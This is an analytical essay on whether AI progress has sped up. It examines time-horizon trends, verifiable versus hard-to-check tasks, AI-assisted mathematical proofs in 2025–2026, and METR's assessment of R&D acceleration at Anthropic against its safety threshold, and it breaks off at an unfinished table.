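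Equal increases in task length aren't necessarily equal increases in difficulty, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If other fields also have ranges where difficulty barely rises with task length, a field could show a very short doubling time simply because its models were passing through one.

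A later study, *Think Fast* (2026), found less variation between fields, but it tested models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Their time horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the task category. That is a spread of about 1.6-fold, though the estimates were noisy because several categories contained few benchmarks. If training in long reasoning had made some fields advance faster than others, removing the reasoning should narrow the differences, as it seems to here. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different tasks.

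### Do tasks that a computer can check improve faster?

Many researchers expect AI to improve fastest on verifiable tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a computer can score millions of attempts at a coding problem but not millions of business strategies. Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says an AI in training must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one.

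Epoch's results on the 2024 speed-up fit this hypothesis, since the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. But they hardly test it, because Epoch has no measure of hard-to-check work for comparison.

Evidence on how good models are at each kind of task is easier to find than evidence on how fast they improve. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined attempts by early-2025 AI agents at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that wasn't usable as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality, so automatic scoring would have overstated their usefulness. This gap between writing working code and writing usable code was measured at one point in time, and it could stay the same size for years while both abilities improved at the same rate.

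Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, describes a much larger gap. It estimates that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of 4.

METR can score its own tasks automatically, so the ability to train on a task can't be the whole explanation. Redwood Research adds that an AI that can test its own work can keep finding and fixing mistakes for as long as its budget lasts. The author suspects that this matters more than the ability to train on the task. In his experience, the gap between tasks the AI can check itself and tasks only the developer can check is much larger than the gap between tasks only the developer can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

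His impressions are mixed on whether different abilities are improving at the same pace. He thinks AI models' taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than their agentic abilities. But he also estimates that their horizon on ordinary internal tasks at AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this ratio was not growing rapidly. If the ratio is constant, both horizons double at the same rate.

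Figures from Anthropic also count against a simple division. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports the share of problems that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could solve in September 2025 and May 2026. Converting the shares to log-odds allows for the S-shaped curve of test scores:

| Kind of problem | September 2025 | May 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% | at least 0.8 |
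| Routine | 65% | 90% | 1.6 |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% | at least 1.8 |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% | at least 2.5 |

The open-ended problems improved most, even after this correction. The comparison is rough, because the four groups may differ in how sharply success rises with ability. Open-ended problems can also be easy to check. Finding the cause of an obscure fault may take a lot of exploration, but the repair is easy to confirm once the program runs correctly.

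People who judge hard-to-check work only as good enough or not may also miss real progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models released over about three years could reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts. Judged on whether the whole experiment worked, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

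The author adds that in 2023 the job itself would have looked impossible to check automatically, because the attempts were too far from correct for any checklist to tell them apart. This is a useful warning that whether a task is verifiable can change over time. But the example is a single programming job with a known right answer, and may not be much like judging whether a new research idea is worth pursuing.

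There is good evidence that models are stronger in some kinds of ability than in others, but the evidence for a lasting difference in how fast those abilities improve is mostly one experienced user's impressions. Better evidence would require people to grade models from before and after 2024 on the same hard-to-check tasks, using a scale finer than pass or fail.

### How the weights change the trend

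If some abilities do speed up while others don't, the trend in a broad indicator depends on how much weight each has. Suppose abilities that are easy to check improve by 8 points a year until 2024 and by 16 points a year after that. Abilities that are hard to check improve by 4 points a year throughout. The yearly rise in the combined index is:

rise = w × (rise in easy-to-check abilities) + (1 − w) × (rise in hard-to-check abilities)

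Here w is the weight on the easy-to-check abilities.

| Weight on easy-to-check abilities | Points a year before 2024 | Points a year after 2024 | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | None |
| 25% | 5 | 7 | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 6 | 10 | 1.7-fold |
| 75% | 7 | 13 | 1.9-fold |
| 100% | 8 | 16 | 2-fold |

Every row correctly describes the same models, so people who disagree about whether the pace of AI progress nearly doubled or rose by two-fifths may just be weighting abilities differently.

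Changing the weights midway, which Lewis suspects happened in the ECI, can exaggerate the speed-up further. Raising a weight from 25% to 75% in 2024 increases the yearly rise from 5 points to 13, a 2.6-fold speed-up, which is larger than the speed-up in any of the underlying abilities.

Epoch found that the ECI's pace roughly doubled. Every ability it measures could have sped up twofold, or abilities carrying half the index's weight could have sped up threefold while the rest kept their old pace. If both halves had been advancing equally fast before, either case would double the index's pace, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2.

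The ECI's weights depend on which benchmarks exist, how many models have been tested on them, and how steep the benchmarks' curves are, so nobody chooses the weights directly. A single test can also draw on several abilities. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of SWE-Bench Pro, which is most sensitive to agentic coding but still somewhat sensitive to mathematics. Work that is hard to score has few benchmarks, so its weight is probably close to zero. A broad indicator could therefore rise twice as fast as before without AI improving any faster at negotiation or at choosing research questions.

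### When to use which

A broad indicator works better for comparing models released years apart. It is also a better first sign that the pace of progress has changed, because scores on a single narrow test can jump when developers train for it.

Narrow indicators are better when a decision depends on a particular ability. A company choosing a programming assistant needs to know how well each model programs, and a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know how well models can hack. Zhu suggests comparing models released around the same time, as a buyer would, so that release date doesn't dominate the ranking. The remaining differences are smaller, and a model's pattern of scores across separate tests becomes more useful.

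To find out whether a speed-up is general, researchers need both narrow and broad indicators, with the narrow ones built independently and the weights in the broad one held fixed. If progress in mathematics, agentic work and human-graded writing speeds up at about the same time, then a speed-up in the broad indicator reflects a general one. If only mathematics and agentic work speed up, publishing the separate rates would be more informative than arguing about their average.

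## What do proofs and discoveries by AI say about the overall pace?

Recent proofs show that AI models can now solve problems that no model could solve a year earlier, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These proofs are much weaker evidence about how fast models are improving, because steady progress can produce a sudden burst of solved problems when a model can try many times and a computer can check every answer.

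### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, the best-known test of AI in mathematics was still the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at that year's contest, and OpenAI reported a breakthrough there. The models wrote the proofs and people graded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that OpenAI's model gave "no answer" on the hardest problem instead of making up a proof.

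The same article describes a Stanford professor who asked OpenAI to try an unsolved problem of his on every new reasoning model. Each answer was wrong until July 2025, when the model still couldn't solve the problem but reported that it couldn't.

AI's first contributions to open problems were modest. In October 2025 a formal proof written largely by AI settled problem 707 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, according to a timeline from Lean FRO, which develops the programming language Lean. A few weeks later the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human input. The solution used techniques from an unexpected part of algebraic geometry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Schmitt labelled each paragraph of the paper as written by a human or by AI.

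Lean, a program that checks proofs, matters to most of what followed. A user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows logically. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, which dates from 2013, reduces the need for repeated manual checking. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem written in the file is the one people care about, because Lean doesn't check that.

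In 2026, AI began resolving famous problems. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September, its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the company's agents took about 88 hours to resolve Navier–Stokes, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to formalise and verify the result in Lean. People had chosen the problem, and OpenAI started work on it after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about rival work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

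The next landmark was in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades with little improvement, researchers hypothesized that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

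*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², but any exponent below 2 is enough to refute the 3SUM hypothesis.

Claude found the central algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. The model adapted a 1982 method for multiplying matrices by leaving out steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other methods but failed.

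The two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm. To apply it to 3SUM and shortest paths, they relied on reductions (ways of converting one problem into another) that people had worked out over many years. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model certified its main results in Lean.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that people had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions.

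On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments and, by his account, far surpassed him in the final stages.

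The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by hand. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and separate programs then checked the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this took a day. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

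The record of AI-assisted proofs extends slightly beyond pure mathematics, into quantum computing. David Turturian, of the start-up Physical Superintelligence, used early access to Claude Fable 5.2 to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an 18-year-old claim about when quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that the proof was formalised automatically in Lean and that leading researchers helped explain it. Although the result concerns physical machines, it is still a proof, so checking it didn't require building or measuring anything.

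### What a rate would need

One success refutes the claim that AI can't do something, just as one algorithm refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. But we can't tell from one success how often AI succeeds at such problems, or whether it succeeds more often than it did six months ago.

A problem's reputation also doesn't show how hard it was by the time AI solved it. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had used no AI. Mathematicians are still checking his 900-page draft. If the proof is correct, a human mathematician could solve the problem in 2026 without AI, which makes Claude's achievement slightly weaker evidence of extraordinary ability.

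Surprise is also a poor measure of the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Tao and the superforecasters may have underestimated how fast AI was improving, or overestimated how far it still had to go.

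To turn solved problems into a rate, researchers would need:

- a fixed list of problems, chosen before anyone knows which ones AI can solve
- the number of problems attempted, including all the failures
- the computing power spent on each attempt
- a record of human help, from choosing an approach to repairing a proof.

A count of breakthroughs alone makes very different events look alike. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, roughly 8,000 times as many as Claude used in the session that produced the 3SUM algorithm, yet each result counts as one breakthrough. The 3SUM algorithm also refuted several related hypotheses, so a tally of refuted hypotheses would count that one discovery several times.

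Failures are especially hard to count because developers have little reason to announce them. Anthropic did describe an earlier failed attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that attempt became public because it produced a new partial result.

An independent advisory group on mathematics and AI has urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

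OpenAI's October release comes closest to meeting these requirements. It included 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of very roughly one in ten, although a group can cover more than one problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those used just as much, the total was equivalent to about 32 hours for each successful group.

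This is a success rate for one model at one time. To measure progress, someone would have to give the same 4,000 problems to an older model and a newer one, with the same budget. Outsiders can't yet do this with the October model, which OpenAI says it is working to release.

Existing lists of open problems could also be used to measure the pace. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the October results included 90 of the 500 top open problems on a list called Proof of Atlas. Erdős's numbered problems are another such list. But a running count of solved problems leaves out failed attempts, the computing power used and the help humans gave. The count also becomes harder to interpret as the easier problems run out, because solving ten a month then takes more ability than it did at first.

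A chart of announcements partly reflects when companies chose to publish, so it can show a burst even if the discoveries were more spread out. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, is dated 23 September but came out with everything else on 6 October. Anthropic shared the 3SUM algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, before they published in October. Physical Superintelligence held its result back until Fable 5.2 was close to release.

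### FrontierMath showed no such burst

FrontierMath meets more of the requirements because its problems are fixed and a model's failures count against its score. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) reports a best score of 94% by September 2026.

The earlier scores below are Epoch AI's, adjusted for the errors in the original problems. If the 94% comes from a corrected version of the same three tiers, we can compare two periods:

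| Period | Corrected score | Gain in log-odds | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to August 2025 | 16% to 47% | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | 47% to 94% | 2.9 | 0.22 |

The monthly gain barely changed, and the difference is well within the error of such scores. Progress on FrontierMath was therefore fast and fairly steady over roughly the period in which AI went from school contests to Navier–Stokes. The comparison is crude, because it uses only three scores, the last of which is close to the maximum, and ends before the autumn's largest batch of results. But it raises the question of how steady progress could lead to so many discoveries at once.

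### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a certain open problem in one attempt, and its ability then rises in equal steps that each add 1 to the log-odds of success. While the chance is small, each step multiplies it by about 2.7.

Now suppose the developer makes 100 independent attempts and has a reliable way to recognise a correct proof. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

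chance of a solution = 1 − (1 − p)^100

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt.

| Step | One attempt | 100 attempts | Expected solutions from 50 such problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 10% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.27% | 24% | 12 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 52% | 26 |
| 4 | 1.97% | 86% | 43 |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the developer goes from solving a few problems to solving nearly all of them. Someone who tried one problem once at each step, as the Stanford professor did with his problem, would have a 97% chance of seeing four failures in a row, and would then conclude that nothing had changed.

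A larger budget can have the same effect without any improvement in the model. At the first step, 10 attempts give a 1% chance of a solution, 100 give 10%, and 1,000 give 63%. If a company starts spending heavily on open problems just as its models improve, the number of solutions reflects both changes.

The example depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the attempts are independent. Trying again helps little if the model keeps returning to the same wrong idea. If 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, the chances become 1, 3, 7 and 18%, and the burst mostly disappears.

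The other assumption is that checking is reliable. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of false proofs. At the first step, 100 attempts produce on average 0.1 correct proofs and one false proof that passes, so about ten in eleven accepted proofs are wrong. At the fourth step, about a third are still wrong, which is too many for acceptance to settle a famous problem. Lean makes such errors very rare, so a developer can search through thousands of bad attempts for one good one.

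This fits Navier–Stokes best, since OpenAI set a large group of agents to work on it. It fits the October release less well, because most of those results came from one agent and one prompt. Still, an agent that thinks for hours can try and discard many approaches, and 4,000 problems offer many chances to succeed. The example shows that steady progress can produce a burst of discoveries, but a real acceleration would produce one too, so the example can't show that progress was steady.

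### An early sign of general change, or a product of cheap checking?

Some people take the proofs as an early sign of a general change in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". On this view, solving such a famous problem requires planning, judgement and original ideas, which a model can also use elsewhere.

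OpenAI's Noam Brown anticipated this more than a year before the Navier–Stokes result, when he told the Stanford professor that improving general reasoning was the most promising route to solving hard mathematical problems. The 3SUM result fits his view in one respect, since Claude found the algorithm while working on a different task that nobody had set up as a search for faster algorithms.

Others suspect that mathematics is a special case. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Matt Pines, who runs Physical Superintelligence, points out that experiments must confirm computed results in physics. If each result took a month to test in a laboratory, testing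 100 one after another would take more than eight years.

Easy checking may not fully explain the results at OpenAI and Anthropic. In both the Navier–Stokes and 3SUM cases, the model found the result first and the Lean version came later, so the models, or the people reading their output, must have recognised the correct argument without a formal check. This supports the view that models have become better judges of their own reasoning. But training on verifiable tasks could have taught them to judge proofs in particular, and that skill might not extend to judging a business plan.

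The October papers provide some evidence that a model's abilities can be uneven. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes her reaction to OpenAI's proof. She thought the paper was too badly written to read without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant. Yet the proof has a Lean certificate, so the model had produced a correct argument on a problem that experts had failed to solve, but couldn't explain it well to one of those experts.

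We would expect this if models improve most at what a computer can score, since no program scores clarity as reliably as Lean checks logic. But the evidence is one reader's first impression of one paper. OpenAI may also have put little effort into the writing, which it says it intends to improve in future releases.

The two views lead to different predictions about work that is hard to check. If the proofs reflect a general change, the same models should soon produce unusually good experimental designs or explanations, as judged by people who don't know which ones came from AI. If the proofs came first because they are easy to check, the gap between AI's results in mathematics and in harder-to-check work should keep widening. More solved problems in mathematics won't show which view is right, because both predict them.

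### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

Even specialists who accept the results disagree about what comes next. Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both study computational complexity, the theory of how much work problems require. They draw opposite conclusions about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The question was still open on 3 December 2026.

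Fortnow's example is finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Nearly all specialists expect that no fast method exists, which would mean that P and NP are different, but this is difficult to prove.

Two results in late November changed Aaronson's expectations. One was a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on a square table of numbers. Both add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but Valiant conjectured that there is no comparably short way to find the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that specialists had long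 considered this a warm-up for P versus NP.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day. The proofs establish different minimum numbers of steps, so OpenAI wasn't just republishing Anthropic's result. Two companies reaching the same goal is better evidence of a general level of ability than one success. The shared date is less informative, because a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does.

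The next day OpenAI released a proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication, the equivalent of the 2 in n², is exactly 9/4. An AI-found method had already reached 9/4 in October, and the November proof shows that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says he had never expected a limit of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

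Aaronson is less sure about the world beyond mathematics. He compares the week to how he would have imagined the start of an AI singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence), but hopes it will "merely" affect hard mathematical problems.

Fortnow responded to the new interest in P versus NP a week later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes P and NP are different, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Such a proof has to show that every efficient method fails, including every neural network with every setting of its weights. He sees no good approach, and compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

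In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he calls the proof of Valiant's conjecture the most important result of the year in his field so far. He and Aaronson disagree about how far such results go towards resolving P versus NP. Valiant's conjecture concerns only calculations built from addition and multiplication, whereas a proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every efficient program for NP-complete problems.

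Even within that narrower setting, a large gap remains. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about n^((log n)^(1/3)) steps, ignoring constant factors, while the best known method takes about 2^n. With base-2 logarithms, the power in the lower bound is about 2.7 for a table with a million rows. It keeps growing with the table, which is enough to prove the conjecture. But the bound is only slightly higher than the conjecture required, and the number of steps the permanent actually needs is still unknown.

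A reader of Fortnow's post objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, so to rule out a proof by AI, Fortnow would have to be confident that people couldn't find one in hundreds of years either. The reader argued that Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, because a proof has to cover every possible arrangement, yet mathematicians proved it with techniques that didn't exist in Kepler's time.

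Both forecasts depend on a judgement of how hard P versus NP is, and we can't infer that difficulty from AI's rate of improvement. If models gain one unit of ability a year, a problem two units away takes two years and one fifty units away takes fifty. Aaronson has at least revised his estimate of the distance in response to new evidence, though that evidence comes from a few days in November.

Fortnow has underestimated AI before, which gives some reason to discount his confidence. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he didn't imagine AI would be finding the proofs themselves within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he believes P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

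## Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

Anthropic's models have probably been improving roughly twice as fast since about October 2025 as they did before. The evidence that the whole industry has sped up again is much weaker. Up to the summer of 2026, the best public scores still followed the straight line that began with the first reasoning models. The case for a second acceleration therefore rests mainly on one company's private data and on outsiders who saw that data but couldn't publish most of it.

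### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch's public dataset and uses item response theory to put them on one scale. There is little overlap between the internal and public scores, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores, even though the numbers look similar.

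To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes:

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means that models are improving twice as fast as before.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how unstable this ratio can be. By Anthropic's figures, the scores of its best models had been rising by 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, a level the trend would have reached about five months later.

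Any ratio of actual to predicted gains measured so soon after a jump will depend heavily on where we place the breakpoint. If we place it at Opus 4.6, the old trend predicts a rise of 2.3 points in the two months to Mythos Preview. The actual rise was about 8.1 points, a ratio of 3.6. If we place it in October 2025, the old trend predicts 6.8 points over six months and the actual rise was 12.6, a ratio of only 1.9. These calculations use just the end points of the lines, whereas Anthropic fits all the record-setting models.

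Later in April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal error. Since Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, it didn't count towards the frontier and couldn't lower the ratio. At that point the data looked more like a single jump than a faster rate.

Estimates since then have been based on more models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 at about 1.7-fold. METR's November estimate was 1.9-fold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this was higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

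### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the pace of progress at any AI company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that their work amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount, code output and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

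Three of the unreleased models matter most for the recent trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026.

METR's estimates differ according to which models it included and how it analysed them:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
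| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The headline figure implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), compares the past year's benchmark progress with progress between October 2023 and October 2025. But the lowest estimate in the second row would mean almost no acceleration, so the result depends at least as much on the analysis as on statistical error. METR's staff also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

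METR suggests two possible reasons why the ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. First, the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores. If so, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the low baseline, and the true ratio is probably closer to 1.4. Second, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores overstate their models' capabilities, and the ratio for Anthropic's models alone may be the better guide.

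The ratio of 1.9 could also be too high for other reasons. The AECI consists largely of verifiable tasks, so it may overstate the improvement in other kinds of work. METR also thinks Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The steeper line on METR's chart rises about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.5.

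The figure could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and evidence that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which can hide progress among the most capable models.

Readers can't check most of this. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what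 drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

METR disclosed two further problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Neither problem seems likely to have changed the estimate of pace much. The redactions are a bigger concern because they cover the evidence on what caused the speed-up.

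### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It doesn't think this was true when the acceleration began in late 2025, and says other causes probably played a large role then.

METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute rises about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But fast, steady growth in compute would also have been behind the earlier trend, so compute could explain a steeper trend only if it were growing faster than before.

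Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the argument against other explanations, which is that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it lasted. The argument isn't conclusive, because a company can keep hiring faster for a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. The report redacts another researcher's favoured explanation, describing it only as a "non-AI factor".

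Staff report much larger gains in their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, employees said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

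A twelvefold speedup for individuals could mean only a twofold speedup for the company. Suppose 55% of the time needed to produce a better model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other 45% goes on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run. The total time then falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half of what it was.

Code output is a more objective measure, but interpreting it also requires a model. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to that figure and found under all of them that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Doubling each researcher's output also might not double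 the pace of progress, because experiments still need computing power.

### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the speed-up is slightly less or slightly more than a doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

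In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

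METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 2, but they are statistically indistinguishable when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. The two conditions also require different comparisons, so a company could satisfy one and fail the other. The slope ratio compares current progress with past progress, while attributing the speedup to AI requires estimating how fast the company would be moving today without AI.

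In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

### What the public scores show

The public ECI offers a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. In Epoch AI's September table, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The pace since then depends on where we stop:

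| End of the series | Rise since Sonnet 4.5 | Points a year | Ratio to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
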